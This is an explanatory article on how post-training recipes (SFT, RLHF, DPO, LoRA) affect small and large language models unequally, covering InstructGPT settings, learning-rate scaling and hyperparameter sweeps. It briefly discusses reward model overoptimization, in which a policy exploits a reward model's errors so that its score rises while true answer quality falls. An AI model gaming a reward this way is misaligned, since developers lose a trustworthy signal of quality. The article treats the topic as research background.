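# Why the same post-training recipe trains small and large language models by different amounts

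## What "the same recipe" holds fixed and what it leaves free

Post-training is the further training that turns a pretrained language model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers tend to release language models in families, with one architecture at several sizes, and researchers use these families to study how behavior depends on size, such as whether larger models flatter users more or tell the truth more often. They usually give every size the same post-training recipe and compare the resulting models. This comparison supports a conclusion about size only if the recipe trained every model by a similar amount. Equal settings do not guarantee that, because the models' width, starting behavior and speed of learning depend on their size.

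Size here means the number of parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers in a model. A 1.3B model has 1.3 billion of them.

### From pretrained model to assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the effect of post-training by comparing how two models continue the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, generates George W. Bush's name, followed by text about governors, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, generates Bush's name and the dates of his presidency, then stops.

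The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. SFT raises the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the example answers. In reinforcement learning terms, the model being trained is a policy, which is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over the answers $y$ that the model might give to a prompt $x$.

Example answers show the model what to write, but they contain no comparison between better and worse answers. For that, developers collect comparisons, in which a person or another AI system picks the better of two answers, and train a reward model on them. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Its training assumes that the gap between two scores sets the odds that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

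$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of one gives about 73%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to raise its score. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A high score is a risky target, because the policy may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the result, which they call overoptimization: past some point the score keeps rising while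 the true quality of the answers falls. RLHF therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the reference policy:

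$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and training changes these probabilities to 90% and 10%. The divergence is then $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats. Multiplying the divergence by the KL coefficient $\beta$ gives the penalty in units of reward. At $\beta = 0.02$ the penalty is about 0.007, so the change improves the training objective if it raises the average score by more than that.

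Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. For each pair it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

which rewards the policy for making the better answer more probable, and the worse one less probable, than they were under the reference policy. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, describe $\beta$ in this formula as the control on the trade-off between fitting the pairs and staying close to the reference policy. Ordinary SFT has no such term. Nothing in its objective holds the model near its starting point, as *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) notes, although researchers can add a KL penalty to SFT as well.

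All these methods change the weights in small steps. At each step, the optimizer uses a batch of examples to compute a direction in which to change the weights, and the learning rate scales how far it moves them. An epoch is one pass through the data. With 12,800 examples, an epoch takes 400 steps in batches of 32 and 1,600 steps in batches of 8. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains small added matrices instead. A learning rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two methods it is for. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the best rate for LoRA at about $10^{-3}$, roughly ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

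### Recipe and dose

A recipe is the full list of choices for a post-training run: the method, the data, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs or steps, the KL coefficient and the reward model. The dose, or effective training strength, is how much the run changes the model's behavior. Unlike a medical dose, it refers to the effect rather than the amount given. A researcher chooses the recipe but can only measure the dose after the run.

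Even an equal change in the weights need not be an equal dose. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measures how strongly a weight update shifts a model's next-token probabilities, relative to a random change of the same length in the same model. Shiromani ran one SFT recipe and one DPO recipe on the 0.5B and 7B versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When the weights of both models had changed by the same fraction, the SFT update scored four to six times as high on this measure at 7B as at 0.5B, and the DPO update scored 1.1 to 2.7 times as high. The 7B results rest on one run per setting, and they do not translate directly into nats because each figure is relative to random changes in its own model.

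Researchers can measure dose in several ways. Training steps and compute are easy to count, but they measure how much training was done, not its effect. KL divergence from the reference policy measures how far the answers have moved in any direction, while the reward gained measures only movement in the direction that the training favors. The most direct measure is the change in the behavior under study, such as the share of flattering answers, but a researcher who equalizes that change across model sizes can no longer report it as a finding.

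These measures can rank the same two runs in opposite orders. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks, including a 3B Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Some runs used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own answers, and others used SFT on fixed answers. The reinforcement learning runs reached higher accuracy on the new task with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model, so they count as the stronger training by accuracy gained but the weaker by KL. The right measure depends on the question. Shenfeld and colleagues were studying how much of its old abilities a model loses, and KL was the better guide to that. In their language models, a curve based on KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

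Gao and colleagues found that KL gives clean trends when the optimization method is fixed, but they advise against using it to compare the amount of optimization between methods, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot while increasing KL only slightly. Studies of model size usually keep the method fixed, so KL is a more defensible measure for them, though the choice still needs justification.

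### Equal settings, equal tuning, equal effect

Since recipe and dose can come apart, "we treated all sizes equally" has at least three meanings.

Under equal settings, models of every size get the same hyperparameter values. For example, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a search over four learning rates on Qwen3-4B, after which the researchers used the same setup for all their models, including Qwen3-8B and two 7B models from the Olmo 3 family. This avoids arguments about what each size needs, but it means the 4B model trained at the best of the four rates for it, while the others used a rate chosen for the 4B model. Using a rate chosen for another model may reduce performance a little or a lot. Mahadik and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with DPO over a grid of learning rates and values of $\beta$, and rated the results on Elo, a scale built from head-to-head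 comparisons. The best and worst combinations were about 295 points apart. The whole gain from DPO over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst combinations scored below the SFT model.

Equal tuning means that every size gets the settings that suit it best. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) ran a small search over batch size and learning rate for each of four Pythia models. The chosen learning rate fell from $10^{-4}$ at 160M to $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$ at 1.4B and 2.8B, and the batch size rose from 192 to 1,536 at the largest size only, so no two models ended up with the same pair of settings. Which settings are best also depends on the criterion, which in this paper was the fastest progress early in training. When Mahadik and colleagues tuned DPO at 4B for chat quality, the best learning rate was $4 \times 10^{-7}$, and when they tuned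 it for a set of fixed benchmarks, it was $2 \times 10^{-6}$, five times higher. Two researchers could therefore both tune every size well and still train the same model quite differently.

A researcher who wants training to have an equal effect on every model size picks a measure of dose, such as KL from each model's reference policy, and adjusts or stops each run so that all sizes reach the same value. The settings may then differ between sizes. Shenfeld and colleagues compared training methods in the same way, measuring how much SFT and reinforcement learning each made the model forget at matched accuracy on the new task.

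The choice among the three approaches depends on what the study is meant to measure. Equal settings show how a given configuration affects each model size. Equal tuning shows what each size can achieve with a given method, and equal effect shows whether sizes still differ after they have changed by the same amount.

In practice, the "same recipe" often keeps some inputs fixed and varies others. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the SFT stage for its model family, which runs from 0.9B to 375B, as a continuation of one recipe, but it trained the 375B model on 330 billion tokens, two mid-sized models on 270 billion, and the 7B and 3.7B models on 250 billion. The 0.9B model received no SFT. Making one input equal can also make another unequal. In one stage of training, *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) selected a separate subset of the data for each model, and the subsets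 were larger for smaller models. It kept the number of steps roughly comparable across sizes, so the smaller models typically stopped before the end of one epoch while the larger ones went through their data once or twice.

### InstructGPT as a worked case

InstructGPT is a good single example of all this because OpenAI published the settings for each model size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the post-training of GPT-3 at 1.3B, 6B and 175B. OpenAI trained one set of SFT models as a baseline and a second, more lightly trained set as the starting point for RLHF.

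| Setting | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline: learning rate | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.03 × 10⁻⁶ |
| SFT baseline: epochs | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Starting model for RLHF: learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.45 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Starting model for RLHF: epochs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Batch size, both SFT sets | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| RLHF: reward model | 6B | 6B | 6B |
| RLHF: KL coefficient β | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
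| RLHF: episodes (answers written and scored) | 256,000 | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| RLHF: policy learning rates tried | 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.74 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the RLHF stage, all three policies had the same 6B reward model, $\beta$ and number of episodes. The batch size was 512 at every policy size, so each policy trained on 500 batches. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6B reward model for all three because it saved compute and because training at 175B could be unstable. They add that sharing it makes the effect of policy size easier to compare. Three different reward models would have meant three different targets, but one reward model can still affect policies of different sizes unequally. The shared $\beta$ has a similar complication, because each policy was penalized for moving away from its own starting model, so the three sizes had three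 different reference points.

Some of the shared values came from tests on only the smallest model, 1.3B. The researchers chose the batch size of 512 from these tests. They also found no benefit from more than 256,000 episodes, but left open whether this would hold for larger models. It is unknown whether either value worked as well for the 175B policy.

The learning rates were instead meant to be equally well tuned, so the team searched for one at each size. Among the models that started RLHF, the chosen rate did not rise or fall steadily with size. The 6B model's rate was about twice the 1.3B model's and more than four times the 175B model's. For these starting models, the team compared five rates each at 1.3B and 6B but only three at 175B, and in the RLHF stage, limits on compute left the 175B policy with only two. The largest model was therefore probably not tuned as well as the smaller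 ones.

Batch size also differs across the SFT rows. The 175B model trained with 8 examples per batch instead of 32, so it took four times as many steps in each epoch. Its learning rate in the baseline runs was about half that of the smaller models, so its learning rates summed over the run come to roughly twice theirs. That sum is only a crude index of how far the weights could move, but it shows that the 175B model could have been trained more aggressively than the smaller models, even though every size ran for 16 epochs and the 175B model had a lower learning rate.

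InstructGPT used the same reward model, $\beta$ and number of episodes for all three policies, but tuned the learning rate separately for each size. The team chose the final checkpoints by human ratings and did not match the policies on KL or gain in reward. This is reasonable for a developer who wants a good assistant at each size, but it was not designed to change each model by the same amount.

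A setting that is the same at every size can affect some sizes more than others, and so distort a size trend in the results. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers under the standard prompt went from 31% in GPT-3 to 30% in InstructGPT at 1.3B, from 22% to 48% at 6B, and from 28% to 71% at 175B. InstructGPT's final RLHF training also mixed in updates on GPT-3's original pretraining text, at the same weight for every size, to protect older abilities. Without that mixture, the 1.3B model gave truthful answers 55% of the time, and the 175B model 76%. The version with the mixture therefore scored about 25 points lower at 1.3B and 4 points lower at 175B, and the drop was larger at 1.3B under all three prompts tested. The team searched learning rates for both versions, so the mixture may not be the only difference between them. Even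 so, the flat result at 1.3B looks like a product of this recipe at this size, and a poor guide to whether RLHF can make a small model more truthful.

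## How one learning rate acts at different model sizes

A learning rate sets how far each weight moves, but the effect of that movement depends on how many weights act together. Wider models have more weights in each layer, so one might expect the same learning rate to train them more strongly. This argument comes from pretraining, and evidence that it applies to post-training is mixed. The best rate for supervised fine-tuning changes little between 0.6B and 32B parameters, but a DPO setting that works well at 1.7B can be among the worst at 4B.

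### The effect of width

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. The length of this list is called the model's width, or hidden size. It is 1,024 in Qwen3-0.6B and 5,120 in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

Most post-training runs use the optimizer Adam or its close variant AdamW. Basic gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes with that weight. Adam first divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so each update moves every weight up or down by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the model.

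Consider one output of a layer, $y = \sum_j w_j x_j$, where each of the $n$ inputs $x_j$ has a size of about 1. An update changes this output by

$$\Delta y = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta w_j\, x_j, \qquad |\Delta w_j| \approx \eta$$

If every weight change has the same sign as its input, all the terms add up and $\Delta y \approx \eta n$. If the signs are unrelated, most of the terms cancel, as the steps of a random walk do, and the typical change is only $\eta\sqrt{n}$. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the output changes by these amounts:

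| Width | Updates align with inputs | Updates do not align |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.0010 |
| 5,120 | 0.154 | 0.0021 |
| Ratio | 5 | 2.2 |

The weight changes should align somewhat with the inputs, because the gradient for $w_j$ equals the gradient for $y$ multiplied by $x_j$. When a model trains on a single example, the signs of the weight changes either all match the signs of the inputs or are all opposite to them, and the change in $y$ is equally large either way. A real update averages over thousands of tokens with different inputs, so it aligns only partly with any one of them. Real runs probably fall between the two columns.

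Pretraining researchers used the aligned case to develop a rule called the maximal-update parametrization. They choose the learning rate so that one update changes a layer's outputs by an amount that neither shrinks toward zero nor grows without limit as the width $n$ increases. Since the change is about $\eta n$, the rate has to fall as $1/n$. A model of width 5,120 therefore needs a fifth of the rate used at width 1,024. This lets a developer tune the rate on a narrow model, which takes less compute, and then calculate the rate for a wide one.

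Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, extended this reasoning to fine-tuning. They analyzed a single trainable layer and simplified Adam to an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient. For full fine-tuning, they again found that the learning rate should scale as $1/n$. The result differs for LoRA because it changes the layer through a product of two matrices, $\alpha BA$. $A$ turns the $n$ inputs into $r$ numbers, $B$ turns those into the layer's outputs, and $\alpha$ is a fixed multiplier. In the usual setup, $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros. After a few updates, the entries of $B$ are about $\eta$ in size, and aligned updates to $A$ have changed each of its $r$ outputs by about $\eta n$. Multiplying these and adding over the $r$ terms shows that the layer's output changes by about $\alpha r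 \eta^2 n$. To keep that change constant at a fixed $r$ and $\alpha$, the learning rate has to fall as $1/\sqrt{n}$, or by a factor of 2.2 between widths of 1,024 and 5,120.

### Why fine-tuning may depart from the rule

The maximal-update rule keeps the change per step constant across model sizes, while a researcher tuning a learning rate wants the lowest loss or the best behavior at the end of the run. In post-training, these goals can require different learning rates. Runs are short and start from a model that can already do much of the task, so the best rate may depend on how far the weights need to move in the available steps. A larger model that starts closer to the target may need to move its weights less, or it may tolerate moving them further.

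The derivation for pretraining also assumes that the weights start random. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) point out in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* that in post-training the starting weights come from an earlier run that the researcher cannot observe, and that nobody can change the width of a finished checkpoint. A comparison across sizes therefore uses separate checkpoints, which differ in depth, in the magnitude of their weights and in what they have already learned.

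The size of the weights matters because a transformer's normalization layers largely cancel the overall scale of many weight matrices, so a step of a given length has more effect when the weights are small. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, found that this complicates learning rates even in pretraining. They trained models from 22M to 707M parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. The best learning rate did not follow a straight power law in model size, and at the largest scales it was higher than the trend from smaller ones implied. The best step size relative to the size of the weights followed a power law more closely. In one test, they predicted the best rate for the 707M model from smaller models, using about a fifth of the compute of the full run. Matching the best loss would have taken 7.9% more compute with the rate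 predicted from ordinary learning rates, compared with 2.2% more with the rate predicted from relative step sizes.

### Depth and numerical precision

Larger models usually have more transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the network, as well as wider ones. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 blocks and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Chen and colleagues, who developed a method called TipSweep for predicting the best learning rate, froze some of a model's blocks and looked for the best rate for each number $k$ of blocks they trained. When the optimizer accumulated its updates in 32-bit numbers, the best rate fell roughly as $1/k$. Their explanation is that each trained block lowers the loss by a similar amount per step, so the total reduction is proportional to $\eta k$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and a good rate keeps that total steady.

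When the optimizer instead wrote its updates directly into weights stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the best rate fell only as $1/\sqrt{k}$ because of rounding. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so any change smaller than 0.00006 rounds back to the old value. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, a weight of 0.02 therefore stays the same, but a weight of 0.002 changes because the spacing there is only about 0.000015. Raising the rate makes each step larger and lets more weights change, so the reduction in loss is proportional to $k\eta^2$, and keeping it constant requires $\eta \propto 1/\sqrt{k}$.

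The two rules held approximately for SFT and DPO on models from 1B to 7B. They also held approximately when Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics with reinforcement learning. There, the fitted exponents were −0.80 for 32-bit updates (predicted −1) and −0.57 for bfloat16 (predicted −0.5).

Numerical precision alone can change the appropriate learning rate eightfold. For full-depth training of a 6.7B coding model, TipSweep gave a rate of $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$ with 32-bit updates and $6.1 \times 10^{-5}$ with bfloat16 updates. Both resulting models solved 64.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. A researcher who saves memory by dropping the 32-bit copy only for the largest models therefore also changes how much the recipe trains them, even if the configured learning rate stays the same.

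These experiments varied the number of trained blocks within one model, so they are only indirect evidence about models of different depths. If the depth rule did apply across models, it would add to the effect of width. Llama-3.1-8B has twice the width and twice as many blocks as Llama-3.2-1B, so its best rate for 32-bit full fine-tuning would then be a quarter of the smaller model's.

### Supervised fine-tuning across sizes

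The sweep in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* shows no fall that steep. It covered six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B and three Llama models from 1B to 8B, with 1,008 planned runs. Each run trained for one epoch on 5,000 examples from one of four business customer datasets. The LoRA runs tested five learning rates from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-3}$, and the full fine-tuning runs tested four from $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$. The best rate was the one with the lowest loss on held-out examples.

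For LoRA, the best learning rate stayed at about $10^{-3}$ across all sizes in both families. Using that rate everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each case separately. For full fine-tuning, the best rate was near $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The best LoRA rate was typically about 33 times higher, although the paper also loosely calls the gap an order of magnitude.

To estimate the dependence on width, the researchers fitted a law of the form

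$$\eta_{\text{best}} = C \cdot M \cdot \left(\frac{2000}{n}\right)^{p}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $M$ a multiplier for LoRA. An exponent $p$ of 1 corresponds to the maximal-update rule for full fine-tuning, and an exponent of 0 means that width makes no difference. For full fine-tuning the estimate was 0.27 in Qwen3, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.75, and 0.00 in Llama, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.97.

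Both intervals include zero, but also 0.5, the value for updates that do not align with their inputs. Over the fivefold range of widths in Qwen3, an exponent of 0.27 means that the best rate falls by a factor of 1.5, and 0.75 means a factor of 3.3. Neighboring rates in the sweep were about three times apart, so it would mostly miss a fall by a factor of 1.5. The Llama models span only a twofold range of widths, so even the full $1/n$ rule would only halve the rate, which is less than one grid step. The LoRA result has the same problem. Its fitted exponent was indistinguishable from zero in both families, but the same grid point could be best at every size even if the best rate fell by the predicted factor of 2.2.

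The data are evidence against the steepest predictions for full fine-tuning, including the fourfold fall from combining width and depth in Llama, but they are consistent with a mild decline. They are much stronger evidence that, on these tasks, developers mostly don't need to retune LoRA for each model size to get a low loss. For full fine-tuning, the choice of data mattered at least as much as model size. The best rate was about twice as high on the dataset with the most answer tokens per example as on the one with the fewest.

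The same LoRA rate also worked for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where it was the best tested rate in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It has 30.5 billion parameters but is only as wide as Qwen3-1.7B, so parameter count can be a poor guide to width.

Model size did matter at high learning rates. The 38 runs that failed to improve on the pretrained model were all LoRA runs at the top rate, $3 \times 10^{-3}$, and they included all 16 Llama-3.1-8B runs at that rate. Other runs at the top rate improved at some point but ended well above their lowest loss. These were concentrated in Qwen3 models of 4B and larger and in Llama-3.2-3B. The paper attributes the failures to larger models having lower optimal rates, but this is hard to reconcile with its finding that the best LoRA rate stays roughly flat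 across sizes. Another possibility is that the best rate hardly changes as models grow but the highest safe rate falls, so a rate that is high but usable for a small model could ruin a large one.

The safe range also depends on the schedule, which sets how the learning rate changes during a run. The main sweep lowered the rate gradually. When the researchers instead held it constant for Qwen3-8B with LoRA, the average loss was 0.045 nats higher at $10^{-3}$ and about 2 nats higher at $3 \times 10^{-3}$. Two recipes with the same nominal learning rate can therefore produce considerably different results if only one lowers the rate during training.

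### Rules for converting between LoRA and full fine-tuning

The formula for the best rate comes from an earlier sweep by the AI company Thinking Machines, described in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). The company tuned 14 Llama and Qwen models on Tülu 3, a dataset of instructions and answers. In the best fit, LoRA rates were 9.8 times as high as full fine-tuning rates. The best rate depended on width differently in Qwen3 and Llama, but within each family the dependence was the same for LoRA and full fine-tuning. *LoRA Primer*, the company's guide for users of its training service, therefore recommends a LoRA rate 10 times the full fine-tuning rate for all model sizes.

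Thinking Machines observed a roughly constant ratio of the best LoRA learning rate to the best full fine-tuning rate, but its researchers say they have no adequate theory for it. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, the ratio should grow as $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the model's width, because the best LoRA rate falls more slowly with width than the full fine-tuning rate. A different derivation by Thinking Machines gives a ratio of $n/(2\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is its LoRA scaling factor of 32. That would be 16 at a width of 1,024 and 80 at 5,120.

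The gap between ratios of 10 and 33 may be smaller than it looks, since it is only one step on a grid with rates about three times apart. Run length may also contribute to the gap. Because $B$ starts at zero, changes to $A$ have almost no effect at first, and LoRA learns slowly until $B$ has grown. Thinking Machines therefore suggests a factor of about 15 for runs shorter than roughly 100 steps. Runs in the Qwen3 and Llama sweep lasted between 78 and 625 steps, depending on the batch size.

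The best LoRA learning rate also depends on how the developer sets up the two matrices. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with the usual starting values reversed, so that $B$ started with random values and $A$ with zeros, and used a multiplier of 1. The best LoRA rate then matched the best rate for full fine-tuning and was more than ten times lower than under a standard setup. Rank, the number $r$ of intermediate values, can also matter. In their theory, with the usual starting values and a multiplier of 1, the best rate halves whenever the rank quadruples. This dependence largely disappears when the multiplier is proportional to $1/r$.

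Holding the rank fixed across sizes also means that the trained matrices are smaller relative to the model in larger models. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the matrices trained at rank 64 were equal to 12.6% of the parameters in Qwen3-0.6B but only 3.1% in Qwen3-32B.

### DPO across sizes

Mahadik and colleagues found much less agreement between model sizes in DPO. They gave Qwen3 models at 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B the same SFT stage, then ran DPO for one epoch (2,031 steps) on about 259,000 preference pairs. They tested models of every size on the same nine settings, which combined three learning rates ($1$, $2$ and $4 \times 10^{-6}$) with three values of $\beta$ (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). At each size, they also tested other settings they expected to work well.

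They scored every model on four chat benchmarks, in which another language model judges the answers, and on seven fixed benchmarks covering mathematics, science questions and similar tasks. The 295-point Elo gap at 4B means the best setting would beat the worst in about 85% of head-to-head comparisons, while the DPO model would beat the SFT model in about 73%.

The best learning rate at each size depended on which benchmarks counted:

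| Model | Chat benchmarks | Fixed benchmarks | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 × 10⁻⁶ (highest tested) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ (highest tested) | 8 × 10⁻⁶ (highest tested) |
| 4B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ (lowest tested) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ (lowest tested) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ (highest tested) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ (highest tested) | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

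On the chat benchmarks, the best learning rate fell tenfold between 1.7B and 14B. Even the full $1/n$ rule would predict only a 2.5-fold drop, matching the growth in width between those models. The fixed benchmarks showed no clear trend. Seven of the fifteen values in the table lie at the edge of the tested range, so the true optimum in those cases could be outside it.

Mahadik and colleagues also ranked the nine shared settings at each size and compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On the chat benchmarks, the correlation was 0.70 between 0.6B and 1.7B, and between 0.48 and 0.82 among the three larger models. It was negative for every pairing of a small model with a larger one, from −0.72 to −0.13, so settings that ranked high for the small models tended to rank low for the larger ones. With all eleven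 benchmarks, the reversal remained, but the rankings for the larger models no longer matched well, with a correlation of −0.02 between 8B and 14B.

Regret measures how well a setting tuned on a small model works at another size, with 0 for the best of the nine settings at the target size and 1 for the worst. Across all eleven benchmarks, the best shared setting at 1.7B was a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ with $\beta = 0.01$, which was also the best at 0.6B. Its regret was 0.997 at 4B but only 0.287 at 8B. It would be odd for a setting to do so badly at 4B and fairly well at 8B if the best learning rate simply declined with size.

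Chance may explain part of this. Each setting had only one training run, so the study cannot show how much the rankings would change with a different random seed. The chat rankings are also noisier for the smallest model, at 0.6B, where the rankings from two judge models had a correlation of −0.27, compared with at least 0.90 at the other sizes.

The reversal in rankings could also be partly due to the training software. The DPO runs at 0.6B and 1.7B used one system to distribute work across GPUs, and those at 4B and above used another. The rankings reverse between the same two sizes, 1.7B and 4B, but the paper does not discuss this overlap. Such systems can differ in the precision at which they store and update weights, and the TipSweep results show that this can shift the best learning rate severalfold. It is unclear whether that happened here.

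### A different dataset and shorter runs

Changing the preference data changed the best settings for the larger models. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the shared grid on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 training pairs. By the score over all eleven benchmarks, the best learning rate was $4 \times 10^{-6}$ at every size, the highest in the grid. The best $\beta$ on the original data had been 0.01, the lowest value, at every size. On UltraFeedback it was 0.04, the highest value, at every size except 0.6B. Reusing the best setting from the original data gave a regret of 0.00 at 0.6B, 0.25 at 1.7B, 0.67 at 4B, and 1.00 at both 8B and 14B.

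This comparison also changes the length of training. An epoch of UltraFeedback took about 469 steps instead of 2,031, so the weights had fewer steps in which to move. At 8B and 14B, the best shared rate on the original data was $10^{-6}$. Multiplying rate by steps gives about 0.0020 for those runs and 0.0019 for the best UltraFeedback runs. The match may be a coincidence, especially since the UltraFeedback optimum is at the edge of the grid, but it suggests that the larger models had a limit on total movement rather than on the learning rate itself. The smaller models don't fit this pattern, because their best shared rate was $4 \times 10^{-6}$ on both datasets.

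The UltraFeedback runs also show that the training system, a possible confound, did not by itself force a low optimal learning rate. The 8B and 14B models used the same system for both datasets, but their best learning rates on the two datasets were at opposite ends of the shared range.

Mahadik and colleagues recommend choosing settings through short trial runs on the target model rather than borrowing them from another size. On the original data, they compared the ranking of settings after 600 steps, about 30% of the run, with the final ranking. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.90 for the models up to 8B and 0.63 at 14B. At 4B, the leading setting at step 600 was also the best at the end, whereas the setting chosen at 1.7B was nearly the worst of the shared settings. Early results can still mislead. On UltraFeedback, the chat ranking at 1.7B after 96 steps had a correlation of only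 0.08 with the final ranking, which rose to 0.72 after 144 steps.

Matching models by size across families was no more reliable. The correlation between rankings was 0.67 for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, but −0.40 for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Why the two sweeps differ

The two sweeps don't establish that learning rates transfer across model sizes in SFT but not in DPO. They differ in too many other ways, including their data, run lengths and methods of comparing settings.

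The grids alone could make the results look more different than they are. The SFT researchers tested rates about three times apart and measured how much a shared rate would raise the loss. Mahadik and colleagues ranked settings whose learning rates spanned only a factor of four, hardly more than one step of the SFT grid. Rankings ignore the size of the differences, so nine almost equally good settings can come out in very different orders. Had the SFT researchers ranked nine settings in such a narrow range, they might have found reversals too. But the 295-point spread at 4B shows that some of the DPO differences were large, and even the coarser SFT grid would have shown a tenfold drop in the best rate.

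The choice of metric is another possible explanation, since the SFT sweep selected rates by validation loss and the DPO study selected them mainly by benchmarks. In the DPO grids, validation loss correlated only weakly with benchmark scores, with pooled rank correlations between 0.10 and 0.18. But when Mahadik and colleagues chose DPO settings by validation loss alone in a preliminary search, the best rate still fell with size, from $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$ at 1.7B to $4.4 \times 10^{-6}$ at 14B. That search is weaker evidence than the main grids because it used differently trained SFT models and only 20 trials per size, but it makes the metric unlikely to be the only explanation.

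The training method remains a serious possibility. SFT trains the model toward particular answers, and overshooting them raises the loss. DPO rewards a growing gap between the better and worse answers, and the model can widen that gap in ways that do not improve its writing. If larger models separate the pairs faster, they might sooner reach the point where more training harms their writing, even at the same learning rate. Neither study tests this. Shiromani's comparison of 0.5B and 7B models does not support it either, because the effect of a weight update differed more between the two sizes under SFT than under DPO.

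### Equal loss does not mean equal change in behavior

Even if the flat result for SFT is exactly right, it shows only that one learning rate brings each model close to its own lowest loss. To study behavior, we need to know how far each model has moved from its starting point and whether the models have moved by the same amount, which this result does not show.

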